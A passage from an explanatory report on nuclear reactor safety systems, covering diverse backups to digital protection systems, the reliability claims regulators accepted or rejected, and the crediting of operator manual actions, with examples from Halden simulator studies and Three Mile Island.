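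In the US-APWR, signals from the diverse backup and the protection system meet inside the safety logic system, the digital layer that sends instructions to individual pumps and valves. The backup's signals therefore pass through cabinets of the system it is supposed to back up. Mitsubishi argues that this is acceptable because the output modules in those cabinets use safety-grade logic elements that a software failure cannot affect. The protection system's reactor trip does not use these modules, so a hardware fault that blocks the trip should not also block the backup.

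That argument has to be right, because a defect in the priority modules could defeat both systems at once. In the earlier example, a protection system and a fully independent backup failed together 5 times in 10 million demands. Now suppose both send their commands through the same kind of module, and a shared defect disables those modules once in 100,000 demands:

0.00001 + 0.0000005 ≈ 0.00001

The combination is now about 20 times worse, and improving the backup would make almost no difference. The module would account for nearly all of the risk, even though it would be more reliable than either system.

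The IAEA therefore warns that priority modules may need diversity of their own, particularly if they use programmable technology. Designers can justify a module by keeping it simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and internal states. Some instead use relays or, as at the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland, two different types of module.

The designer also has to decide which command takes priority when the two systems disagree. This is easy for a reactor trip, because tripping is the safe action. It is harder for a valve that feeds water to a steam generator. Opening the valve removes heat from the core, but closing it may be safer if that steam generator has a broken pipe. The IAEA asks designers to decide this for each function. They should consider what happens if either system fails to act, acts wrongly or contradicts the other, and whether a manual command should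 override an automatic one.

Westinghouse avoided some of these conflicts by allowing the backup to command equipment only in the direction that starts a safety function. A false signal from the backup could then open a cooling valve but could not close one that the protection system had opened. Someone must still decide in advance which direction is safe.

### The IAEA's criteria

The IAEA's 2018 document, which collects national practice and is not a binding standard, reports that countries have not agreed on how much diversity is enough. Some give the backup the same safety classification as the protection system, and others give it a lower one. The backup can range from a few functions that use the protection system's sensors to a system nearly as large as the protection system, with its own rooms and instruments.

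The IAEA's most useful advice is to decide first which fault the backup should guard against. Different electronics protect against a defect in the protection system's hardware or software, but guarding against a mistake in both systems' specifications requires the backup to use a different measurement or take a different action. The US-APWR's backup splits off its sensor signals before any digital processing, so a software fault cannot corrupt them, but a faulty sensor could still give both systems a wrong reading. The AP1000's backup is better protected against faulty sensors because it has separate instruments.

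The two systems must also stay independent during maintenance. Calibrating both with the same faulty instrument could disable both, and the IAEA suggests that some plants should not allow technicians to work on both at the same time. It is less strict about ventilation, which the two systems often share. A plant can justify sharing it if losing ventilation in one division would not affect the others.

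The IAEA also gives reasons against adding too much diversity. Extra systems complicate the plant, increase the risk of false starts and lengthen the operating procedures, which creates more chances for human error. Its review of operating experience found that most potential common-cause failures did not come from software, and that mistakes in requirements and maintenance were more common. This weakens the case for treating software as the main danger, although the IAEA cautions that such failures are too rare for firm statistics. A third system adds little if it controls the same pumps and valves as the first two, because none of them can move a jammed valve.

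### How much does the backup reduce the risk?

Westinghouse used a probabilistic risk assessment both to choose the backup's functions and to justify the design. The assessment modelled the protection system, the backup and the plant control system separately. It assumed that when one software or hardware module fails, every module of that type fails with it. Ewald and colleagues report that the resulting contribution to core damage was "acceptably low", but they give no figures, so their report does not show how much of this result is due to the backup.

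Multiplying the failure probabilities, as before, gives a rough estimate of the backup's benefit. Suppose the plant needs a trip once a year and the protection system fails 5 times in 100,000 demands. The backup's two automatic subsystems, which must agree, fail once in 50 demands. If the crew fails to use the manual switch one time in ten, independently of the automatic failure, the backup and the crew together fail once in 500 demands. They then cut failed trips from 5 in 100,000 years to 1 in 10 million years. The numbers are illustrative, and not every failed trip would damage the core.

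The 500-fold improvement depends on the backup still working after a fault disables the protection system. Westinghouse assumed that it would, because the two designs differ. If one in ten of those faults also disabled the backup and its switches, the improvement would fall to about tenfold. The power-off test supports the assumption for the manual switches, but no equivalent test checks the automatic logic for a design mistake that both systems share.

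## Must the backup be free of software?

The NRC accepts diverse backups that run on programmable chips, such as the automatic part of the AP1000's backup. Britain's regulator was stricter with the EPR, a pressurised water reactor from the French companies EDF and AREVA, and the companies eventually added a backup with no computers in its protective path. Both regulators worry about the same kind of defect, but they differ over how much reliability a designer may claim for software when nobody can test the claim.

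### The one-in-a-billion claim

The British review examined the EPR design separately from any site. The reactor's protection system used the Teleperm XS computer platform. Another platform, SPPA-T2000, ran most of the ordinary controls and a second set of protective functions. EDF and AREVA claimed that the shared processing parts of Teleperm XS would fail once in 100,000 demands and those of SPPA-T2000 once in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both platforms would fail together once in a billion demands.

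The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear safety at the time, thought the individual figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, nuclear standards and guidance normally allow no better than 1 in 10,000 for a single computer-based system, and advisers to France's regulator used the same limit. As far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed SPPA-T2000 to the nuclear standards for protection systems.

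The regulator compared the claim with the one made for Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water reactor. Sizewell B has a computerised protection system with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and a second system built from magnetic logic elements called laddics. For the most frequent faults, its owners claimed a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 million. EDF and AREVA were therefore claiming a hundred times better reliability for two computer systems than Sizewell B's owners had claimed for a computer system and a hardware system.

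The EPR's figure also left almost no room for shared faults. Suppose that 1% of the faults that disable Teleperm XS also disable SPPA-T2000, which is plausible since the same company originally developed both. The chance that both fail becomes

0.00001 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001] ≈ 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million, a hundred times worse than the claim. By the rule given earlier, demonstrating one in a billion directly would take about three billion tests without a failure.

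EDF and AREVA could not simply lower the claims, because their own sensitivity study showed that more credible figures would bring the estimated risk close to or beyond HSE's Basic Safety Levels, the limits it expects new plants to meet. HSE also objected that less important computer systems could send commands to more important ones, and that the control room had no manual controls or displays in Class 1, the highest British safety class.

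In April 2009 HSE formally raised these concerns and suggested a hardware backup like the one at Olkiluoto 3, the EPR then under construction in Finland. British law requires an operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and EDF and AREVA would have struggled to argue that a hardware backup was impracticable when another EPR was getting one.

The companies agreed to add the backup, lower their claims for the computers, allow network communication only outward from the protection system, and provide Class 1 controls and displays. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), formed from HSE's nuclear directorate in 2011, accepted the design in December 2012. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) concludes that these changes resolved the main concerns about the architecture, although much of the detailed design did not yet exist.

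Nobody could confirm Sizewell B's combined figure by testing either, so HSE's argument depends on a judgement that a computer and a set of magnetic circuits are less likely to share a defect than two computers are. This judgement seems reasonable for software defects, but less so for a mistake in the requirements that both systems follow.

### The Non-Computerised Safety System

EDF and AREVA called their hardware backup the Non-Computerised Safety System (NCSS). If all the computer systems fail, it has to bring the reactor to a stable, non-hazardous state and keep it there until technicians restore the computers. According to their pre-construction safety report, *PCSR* (2012), the NCSS automatically trips the reactor and turbine and starts some of the emergency equipment. Operators start further functions from a panel of conventional switches, whose commands pass through the NCSS cabinets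 to the switchgear.

The system has four separately powered divisions that exchange signals over dedicated wires. Up to the voting stage, a lost signal counts as a call for action, but the final outputs are energize-to-actuate, like those of the AP1000's backup. Each division generates its signals in duplicate to reduce false starts, and a clock signal helps reveal failed circuits.

The NCSS and the computers still shared some equipment. In the 2012 design, sensor signals reached the NCSS through conditioning electronics that also served other systems, and a shared fault there could send wrong signals to all of them. According to ONR, the modifications that EDF and AREVA later proposed included separate types of sensor conditioning. The NCSS also relies on a "life signal" from the computers to show operators whether SPPA-T2000 is working. If a computer kept sending that signal while giving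 wrong commands, the crew would find it harder to recognise that it had failed.

The requirement for the Non-Computerised Safety System is slightly less strict than the name suggests. A small computerised gateway reports the system's status to the main control network, though it takes no part in protection. In *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, the regulator, ONR, was also prepared to consider field programmable gate arrays, but not microprocessors, in the protective logic itself if the companies supplied extra evidence, including independent assessment. The modules that EDF and AREVA describe use hardwired circuits instead.

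The first British EPRs are under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In March 2014 the regulator was not satisfied with the evidence for the site's safety electronics, partly because suppliers were still developing several systems, according to ONR's *NNB GenCo Ltd* (2014). Ten years later the supplier of the NCSS, TechnicAtome, was running factory tests on it in France, according to ONR's inspection report *Hinkley Point C* (2024). The tests of version 2.0 were a rehearsal, and version 2.1 was to undergo the full acceptance test before delivery.

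The inspector was satisfied with the arrangements but found a problem in a software tool that generates checksums, which help engineers trace test scenarios and reports. The inspector also wanted a more formal check of the scenarios. Evidently, testing a backup can depend on software even when the backup contains none.

UNICORN, the hardware platform inside the NCSS, is the first of its kind and was made specifically for Hinkley Point C. It therefore has no operating record, whereas Teleperm XS has run in many reactors. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the first control cabinets to reach installation and commissioning on site were for the turbine side and the electrical distribution. The NCSS had presumably not reached that stage. NucNet's *Second Reactor Pressure Vessel Arrives at Hinkley Point C From France* (2026) reports that workers were still fitting pipes,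 cables and equipment in Unit 1 in January 2026.

### Rolls-Royce gives the hardware the higher class

At Hinkley Point C, the computerised protection system is Class 1 and the hardware backup is Class 2. Rolls-Royce SMR reversed these classes in its 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, which is going through the same kind of British review.

| | Diverse protection system | Reactor protection system |
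|---|---|---|
| Technology | Hardwired, not programmable | Complex and programmable |
| Safety class | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant divisions | 4 | 3 |
| Target for failure on demand | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The targets multiply to 1 in 10 million, the same as the Sizewell B claim and a hundred times less ambitious than the EPR's original figure. Rolls-Royce SMR can also provide its most demanding safety evidence for the simpler system, because it is easier to argue that a small set of fixed circuits is correct than that a large program is.

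ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) points out the novel consequence that the programmable system, despite its lower class, sometimes acts before the hardwired one. Its more complex functions shut the reactor down in a way that makes restarting easier. If it fails, the simpler hardwired system acts later and has to work from whatever state the plant has reached by then. ONR left the full implications for the next stage of the review.

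In its 2024 assessment, the regulator strongly supports the choice of hardware. It finds that the hardwired system has "strong potential" to be independent of the programmable one, and treats the approach as current good practice for British nuclear plants. It also calls the decision "an exemplar" of designing for cyber security, because an attacker cannot reprogram hardwired circuits. It judges that this choice considerably reduces the risk that a cyber attack could cause an unacceptable release.

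However, the assessment covers an early design, and Rolls-Royce SMR had not selected the technology for any of the platforms. It planned to use the same hardwired platform for monitoring severe accidents, so a defect in it could affect two layers of protection that should be independent. Its trial cyber security assessment assumed, without credible justification, that an attack could affect only one of the three programmable divisions. The regulator told the company that its method did not show whether the claimed independence between systems would hold during an attack.

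The third step of the review began in August 2024 and was planned to finish by December 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*. The regulator has since asked for more work in related areas. One plan from Rolls-Royce SMR (2026) addresses an observation about the diversity of components, and another addresses an observation about the company's cyber security submissions. The favourable 2024 judgement should be treated as provisional until ONR publishes its final assessment.

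### The industry's case

The American industry argues that regulators exaggerate the danger from software and underestimate what a separate backup costs. In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, reviewed more than 300 problems with digital equipment at American nuclear plants between 1987 and 2007, about 50 of which involved safety-related equipment. It concluded that software had been no more troublesome than other sources of common-cause failure, and that many of the problems came from mistakes in requirements, settings or maintenance.

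The Nuclear Energy Institute uses similar reasoning in a policy argument. Its draft guidance, NEI 20-07, proposes design objectives meant to make a software common-cause failure unlikely. A designer who met them could argue that the remaining risk did not justify a separate system. On this view, an owner gets little credit for building better software if the rule assumes failure regardless.

A diverse backup also costs money to design, license and test, and it needs spare parts and trained staff for as long as the plant runs. When Duke Energy replaced the protection systems at its Oconee plant in South Carolina with digital equipment, the project included additional ways to start the injection pumps. The industry argues that requiring such backups discourages owners from replacing ageing analogue equipment. If so, the requirement could keep plants running with worse protection systems than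 the digital ones they would otherwise install.

Another objection is that a backup can act when it isn't needed. How much this matters depends on what the backup starts. Suppose a backup acts by mistake once in 1,000 years, and one needless trip in a million leads to core damage. The extra risk is one in a billion per year, which is negligible beside the risk of a failed trip. If one needless depressurisation in 1,000 led to core damage, the same rate of mistakes would add one in a million per year, the limit of what the NRC regards as insignificant. On these illustrative numbers, false starts seem a poor argument against an automatic backup trip but a fairly good one against automating depressurisation.

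### How much does a clean record prove?

EPRI's record is useful evidence about failures that happen often. Suppose a protection system has run for 1,000 reactor-years, with one real demand per reactor-year, and has never failed. By the rule of three, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 3 times in 1,000 demands. To support the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 demands that EDF and AREVA first claimed, the system would have to meet about 300,000 demands without a failure, which would take 750 years at 400 reactors.

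Rare defects are a bigger problem, because most real demands are ordinary ones such as a turbine trip. Suppose every plant has a software defect that appears only during a kind of leak that each plant suffers once in 10,000 years. The chance of getting through 1,000 reactor-years without seeing that leak is

e^(−1,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.90

Even if the defect were present everywhere, the record would be spotless nine times out of ten. An engineer who initially put the chance of such a defect at 10% should still put it at about 9% after seeing the record. The clean record therefore provides almost no information about the defect, even though the protection system exists to handle leaks of that kind.

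Operating hours are also better evidence about a supplier's platform than about a particular plant's system. The same operating software may run at dozens of reactors, but each plant has its own logic, limits and connections, and these have no long operating record that would have revealed mistakes in them.

The industry's point about mistakes in requirements holds despite this criticism, and the IAEA's review of operating experience supports it. A clean software record does not show that a backup is unnecessary, but the causes of past failures should affect what the owner builds.

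### Two kinds of chip in one system

NuScale Power, an American developer of small reactors, built diversity into its main protection system instead of adding a separate diverse actuation system. Its platform uses two types of field programmable gate array. One type loads its configuration into memory at power-up, while the other stores it permanently on the chip. Of the four groups of sensors and electronics that vote on a trip, two use the first type and two use the second. The two separate divisions that act on the votes also use different types. The NRC approved the platform in 2017.

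If a defect stops every chip of one type during an accident, two groups stop voting, but the other two can still supply the two votes needed, and their division can act alone. The system loses redundancy, because both remaining groups now have to respond. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the vote fails about once in 500. If the defect instead makes both affected groups vote for a trip, the reactor shuts down needlessly, since two votes are enough.

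This approach suits NuScale's reactor. Its control rods drop and its emergency cooling valves open when they lose power, and the cooling needs no pumps, so the surviving division needs to do little. The manual switches also bypass the programmable chips and connect to simple fixed logic further downstream.

Using two types of chip protects well against defects in the chips or in the manufacturers' design tools. It protects less well against a mistake in the specification, because both types carry out the same safety functions. NuScale partly addresses this by using different measurements to detect some accidents.

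### Testing every case

A designer can also make the logic simple enough to test completely. A two-out-of-four voter with no memory has four on-off inputs, so there are only 16 input combinations. Engineers can try each one and check the output. If all 16 outputs are correct, there is no untested combination in which the logic could give a wrong output, whether it runs on relays or a programmable chip.

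The number of cases doubles with every extra input. It also doubles with every bit that the device stores, because the device may respond differently to the same inputs depending on what it remembers. With n on-off inputs and m stored bits, there are

N = 2^(n + m)

cases to test. The table gives the time this takes at a million tests a second.

| Device | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs, no memory | 16 | A fraction of a second |
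| 20 inputs, no memory | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 20 inputs, 10 stored bits | About 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 20 inputs, 32 stored bits | About 4.5 million billion | 143 years |
| Four sensor readings of 16 bits each, no memory | About 18 billion billion | 585,000 years |

Even one kilobyte of memory, tiny by modern standards, has about 10^2,466 possible states. Faster equipment helps little, because a test rig a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more bits in the same time. A real module with mechanical relays may take a hundredth of a second per test, and at that rate the testing listed in the table as 18 minutes would take four months.

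The formula applies only if engineers can set the memory directly to any state. If they can control only the inputs, they have to test sequences of inputs. A device with n inputs has 2^(nk) possible sequences of k steps, so four inputs over ten steps give about a trillion sequences, or 13 days of testing. Some states also take a long time to reach. A 16-bit counter has to advance 65,535 times to get from zero to its last value, and any shorter test would miss a defect that appeared only there.

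Designers can reduce the number of tests by dividing the logic into small modules. Ten modules with ten inputs each need 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 tests if they have no memory and share nothing. A single module with all 100 inputs would need about 10^30. Testing the modules separately is not enough if one can influence another in a way that those tests miss, so the designer also has to show that no such influence exists.

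Engineers can sometimes avoid running every case by using model checking, in which software searches a mathematical model of the logic for any state that breaks a stated rule. VTT, Finland's state research centre, has found design errors in reactor control logic this way. The result depends on the model matching the equipment and on the stated rules being the right ones. Exhaustive testing cannot catch a mistake in the specification either.

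Complete testing therefore works for trip votes, priority modules and simple commands, where the designer can keep memory to a few bits. It does not work for a whole digital protection system that filters sensor readings, runs timers and sequences pumps. The functions simple enough to test completely are also the easiest to build from relays or fixed logic, so a programmable chip offers the least advantage for them.

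## When may a plant rely on its operators, and how fast must they act?

Under the policy that Veil sent to the NRC staff, a plant owner can rely on a manual switch instead of an automatic backup if the crew can use it "within an acceptable timeframe". The owner then has to show that the crew will act in time.

Engineers "credit" an operator action when they rely on it in a safety analysis. If an analyst credits the crew with starting emergency cooling 20 minutes into a leak, the core temperature calculation assumes that water flows from that minute on. The analysis does not count other useful things the operators may do during the accident.

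The basic test is

time available ≥ time required + margin

The time available depends on the plant, for example on how long the core can go without fresh water. The time required depends on the crew and has five parts:

- Detection: an alarm or instrument shows the trouble and someone notices.
- Diagnosis: the crew works out what is wrong.
- Decision: the crew finds the right procedure and the supervisor gives the order.
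- Travel: an operator walks to the controls, perhaps after collecting keys or a radio.
- Execution: the operator works the switches and checks that the equipment has responded.

Crews must be able to meet the time limit reliably, not just once. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007 for reviewers of manual actions during fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew succeeds in one attempt out of three, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably in somewhat varying conditions. The time margin has to cover problems that a demonstration tends to miss, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or an operator who is at the far end of the plant.

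### Starting emergency cooling by hand

In the US-APWR leak described earlier, all four digital trains have failed. The backup trips the reactor automatically, but the crew has to start emergency core cooling from the backup panel. This example assumes the analysis shows that the core stays within its limits if water starts to flow within 30 minutes of the leak. The table lists illustrative times in minutes.

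| | Normal case | Late alarm | Walk to a local panel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Diagnosis | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Travel | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Execution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Time required** | 14 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| **Time left over** | 16 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| **Chance of taking over 30 minutes** | 3% | 16% | 22% | 43% |

An alarm could well be late, because designers often set a backup's limits so that the main protection system has time to act first. Operators might also have to walk to a local panel if the switch in the control room did not work.

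The last row treats the time required as the median for all crews and assumes that individual times follow a lognormal distribution:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(30 / T) / σ)

Here T is the time required, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how much crews differ. With σ at 0.4, about one crew in 20 takes nearly twice the median time or longer. In the last column, the crew still nominally passes with two minutes to spare, but would be too late almost half the time.

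The size of the margin is partly a matter of judgement. NRC (2016), in its human-factors guidance for reviewers, accepts a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible mistake. Suppose the longest recovery takes nine minutes, after a crew picks the wrong procedure. The normal case then passes easily and the late-alarm case passes by one minute, but the local-panel case fails by one minute.

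An expert panel that the NRC convened in 2004 suggested a simpler rule for fires, that the time available should be twice the demonstrated time. Only the normal case would pass this rule. The NRC later dropped the regulation it wanted this figure for, and it stresses that doubling is not a requirement. With the spread assumed above, about 4% of crews would still be too late if they had twice the demonstrated time. With a wider spread (σ = 0.6), about 12% would be.

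### Which standards are current?

The American Nuclear Society's standard on operator response times, ANSI/ANS-58.8, used to set minimum times that designers had to allow before crediting an operator action. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, is now marked as historical. According to an extract from an earlier edition in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, these times were design minimums and not a basis for predicting how fast operators would act.

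Its replacement, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking time limits for actions connected with design-basis events or the plant's licensing basis. The society reaffirmed it in October 2024, according to its *LLWRCC Org Chart*. The NRC's 2016 guidance still cites the 1994 edition, but warns that engineers validated its intervals on analogue controls and that the intervals may be wrong for digital ones.

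The 2007 fire guidance covers only actions outside the control room that keep the reactor safely shut down after a fire. Some owners wanted to send people to operate valves by hand instead of separating the valves' cables with fire barriers. POGO, a watchdog group, opposed the NRC's draft criteria for allowing this. The NRC never issued the rule, but owners use the guidance. One plant's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* applies it in 98 pages, with photographs of the equipment. The guidance does not cover digital failures, but reviewers of digital systems use its methods.

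The NRC's 2016 revision of chapter 18 of its review plan covers operator actions credited after a digital common-cause failure. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* lists that revision as the latest. The owner first estimates the time required, step by step, using only the alarms and controls that would survive the failure and the smallest crew the plant may have on shift. Others should then check the estimate independently. Finally, every crew at an existing plant performs the action in a full simulator, in scenarios that include failed displays and several kinds of digital failure.

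The action passes if the crews' average time does not exceed the estimate and each crew's time plus the margin is less than the time available. Suppose five crews take 11, 12, 13, 14 and 19 minutes in the example above. Their average is 13.8 minutes, just below the estimate of 14, and the slowest crew needs 28 minutes with the nine-minute margin, so the action passes. If the alarm came six minutes later, that crew would need 34 minutes, the action would fail, and the owner would have to change the design or the procedure. If such changes do not work, NRC advises considering automation.

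NRC guidance on changes to human actions calls for a detailed review when the risk is high and little or no review when it is low.

### Two meanings of 30 minutes

People in the industry often speak of a 30-minute rule, but it means different things in the United States and Britain.

Under the NRC's 2016 guidance, the staff look more closely at a manual action if the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, and they expect the preliminary check to use at least two methods. An action that takes 14 minutes would need at least 44 minutes available to avoid the closer review. The guidance sets no minimum time before an operator may act. Interim NRC guidance from 2007 was stricter and called for an automatic backup if the crew would have less than 30 minutes to act.

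In Britain the 30 minutes start when the instruments first indicate that protection is needed. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* advises inspectors that safety systems should keep a plant within its limits for about that long without relying on the operators. It also covers actions that operators might take during that time. The advice is not law, and it rests on ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, which mostly provide guidance and are not meant to be used on their own as design standards.

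A British inspector would therefore expect the designer to automate the start of cooling in the example, while an American owner could credit the crew if the simulator results were good enough. The British approach is probably safer for most functions because it does not depend on an estimate of how long diagnosis will take. It is less attractive for depressurisation, where a false start would be dangerous.

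### How do crews perform in simulators?

One of the best tests is the International HRA Empirical Study, which used a research simulator at Halden in Norway. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at a task. Fourteen crews of licensed operators had to find and isolate a steam generator with a broken tube. In a standard version of the accident, they took about 10 to 21 minutes, and one crew missed the 20-minute limit. In a harder version, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation alarms that normally reveal a broken tube did not go off. The same crews took about 20 to 45 minutes, and seven missed a 25-minute limit.

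Later in the harder version, seven of the crews faced a leaking relief valve whose indicator showed it closed. None of them closed the valve behind it within the five minutes allowed.

The operators were trained and used the kind of procedures they normally use, and the main difference between the two versions was how clearly the instruments indicated the fault. That difference matters for a digital failure because it might leave the crew with displays that disagree.

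Fourteen crews is a large sample for such a study, but too small to estimate a failure rate precisely. If seven fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%, with 95% confidence. If none had failed, the rate could still have been as high as 19%. By the rule of three, showing that crews fail less than once in 100 attempts takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and a plant has only a handful of crews.

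Estimates of rarer failures therefore come from models and expert judgement. The best-known table is in the handbook Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. It gives the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event a given time after a clear signal.

| Time since the signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain | None given |
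| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to certain |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 330 |

At 25 minutes, the handbook table implies a failure rate of about 1 in 300, whereas half the Halden crews acted too late in the harder accident. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Halden times include carrying out the action and an analyst would adjust the handbook figure for missing alarms. But the estimate would then depend far more on the adjustment than on the original figure.

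SPAR-H, a method that Gertman, Blackman and colleagues published for the NRC in 2005, makes such adjustments explicit. It starts from 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and multiplies by factors for the conditions. High stress doubles the figure, moderate complexity doubles it again, and barely enough time multiplies it by ten:

0.01 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 0.4

With three unfavourable factors, the method applies a correction that keeps the result below 1:

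0.4 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) ≈ 0.29

The crew would fail nearly three times in ten. The factors are largely judgements, and in the Halden study teams of analysts often disagreed by a factor of ten or more about the same action. The earlier calculations assumed that the crew fails one time in ten, which seems reasonable for a practised action with clear signals but is probably optimistic when the fault is confusing and time is short.

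### Why a trip can take seconds

Operators can trip a reactor within seconds, as the Salem crew did, because they need almost no diagnosis. Several alarms at once or a measurement far outside its limits is reason enough. The switch is within reach, crews practise using it often, and it does the same thing whatever the cause. Because a mistaken trip does little harm, supervisors can train operators to act when in doubt.

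When a steam generator tube breaks, the crew has to identify the leaking steam generator before operating any valves. Isolating the wrong one removes a healthy source of cooling and leaves the leak open. Depressurising by mistake is even worse, because the crew cannot reverse it. In these cases, the crew may be right to hesitate.

Even so, safety analyses do not usually rely on a manual trip within seconds. A crew that often manages it in five seconds may sometimes need a minute, and after a complete loss of feedwater that could be too late.

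### What can go wrong with people

Critics of manual backups argue that operators are least dependable when they are most needed. Stress and overload slow people down. The NRC guidance describes performance under a high workload as "fragile" even when the crew does everything on time, because the crew has no capacity left for another complication. The main reply is that the crew can be given less to work out. Symptom-based procedures, which plants adopted after the accident at Three Mile Island, tell operators what to do if pressure is low and no water is flowing, without requiring them to find the leak first. System-level switches also help, but neither measure helps much if the crew cannot trust the pressure reading.

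Lack of practice is harder to fix. Almost no operator will ever see all four digital channels fail in a real plant, so crews can practice for it only in a simulator. They expect something to go wrong there, which probably makes them quicker to notice it than they would be on a night shift after years without an incident. The NRC expects owners to monitor crews' ability and correct any decline, but not to repeat the full simulator test. Owners keep the monitoring results on site and do not have to report them.

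Research on pilots suggests which skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation step by step. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what came next and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small and control room crews work differently, but the result fits the Halden study. Operators seem more likely to lose the ability to recognise that they need the backup switch than the ability to use it.

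Over-trust has a similar effect. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to point out those events. Licensed operators have far more training than students, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the NRC guidance warns of "underload" in highly automated plants, where people who mostly watch may stop paying attention. An alarm that does not depend on the digital system is a better remedy than telling operators to be vigilant.

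Operators can also stop a safety system that is working properly, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979, or start the wrong one. In June 1985, the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its normal feedwater, and an operator tried to start the emergency supply before the automatic system did. He pressed the wrong pair of buttons, cutting off emergency water to both steam generators. The crew noticed within about a minute, but the valves failed to reopen and the emergency pumps had tripped. Operators ran through locked doors to reset the equipment by hand, and water was flowing again after about 12 minutes.

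Davis-Besse is evidence both for and against relying on operators. An operator made the first mistake with a system-level switch, but operators also rescued the plant after several pieces of equipment had failed. Designers can reduce such mistakes by separating and labelling the buttons clearly, and by locking a safety function in for a short time after it starts (160 seconds in the US-APWR). A much longer lock would also stop a crew from correcting a false start, so procedures have to define when operators may switch emergency cooling off.

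### Reactors that credit no operator action

A designer can avoid these problems by leaving operators out of the safety analysis. Westinghouse does this for the first 72 hours after an accident at an AP1000, and NuScale credits no operator action anywhere in its design-basis analysis. GE Vernova's BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, also relies on passive cooling, but the company's *BWRX-300 Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Preliminary Safety Report (PSR) Chapter 15.4* covers important human actions and how the safety analysis should treat them.

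If nobody has to act for three days, then a late alarm, a slow crew or a long walk hardly matters, and there is time to bring in more people. A plant that allows this much time needs a larger pool of water, a lower power output or a more elaborate set of valves.

These claims usually apply to accidents in which the protection system works. Since a digital common-cause failure counts as beyond the design basis, a plant whose main analysis credits no operator action may still need its operators if the software fails. The 72-hour claim does not cover an AP1000 whose crew has to depressurise the cooling circuit by hand after such a failure.

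Operators can also do harm in a plant that does not need them to act. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised this concern about NuScale's design. During emergency cooling, boiling leaves boron behind in the core, and the steam condenses into water with little boron, which can collect outside the core. If operators later restored the flow in the wrong way, that water could enter the core and restart the chain reaction.

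## How do operators check the plant when the main displays may be wrong?

Operators need one reading to show that the plant needs a manual action and another to show that the action worked. In the US-APWR leak, the crew starts emergency core cooling from the backup panel. If only the failed digital system shows whether water is flowing, the crew cannot tell whether to move on or try something else.

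A display can go blank, in which case the crew at least knows that a reading is missing. It can also show a wrong value that looks plausible. An indicator that works as designed can still mislead the crew if it shows only that a command was sent, not whether the equipment carried it out.

### The relief valve lamp at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at the second unit of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the cooling circuit, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened and the reactor tripped, all as designed. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel indicated that the electric power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the lamp showed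 only that the signal to close had been sent. The plant's owner had added the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. Emergency pumps had started automatically at 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100 because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They feared that the circuit would fill completely, which would make its pressure hard to control. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the pressuriser. The commission concluded that leaving the pumps at full flow would have prevented damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open.

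Other readings contradicted the lamp. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285 °F, and one emergency procedure listed 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the crew was used to readings near 200 °F and attributed the higher ones to leftover heat. An alarm for high water in the containment sump sounded after 11 minutes. The operators closed a second valve in the same line after 2 hours and 22 minutes.

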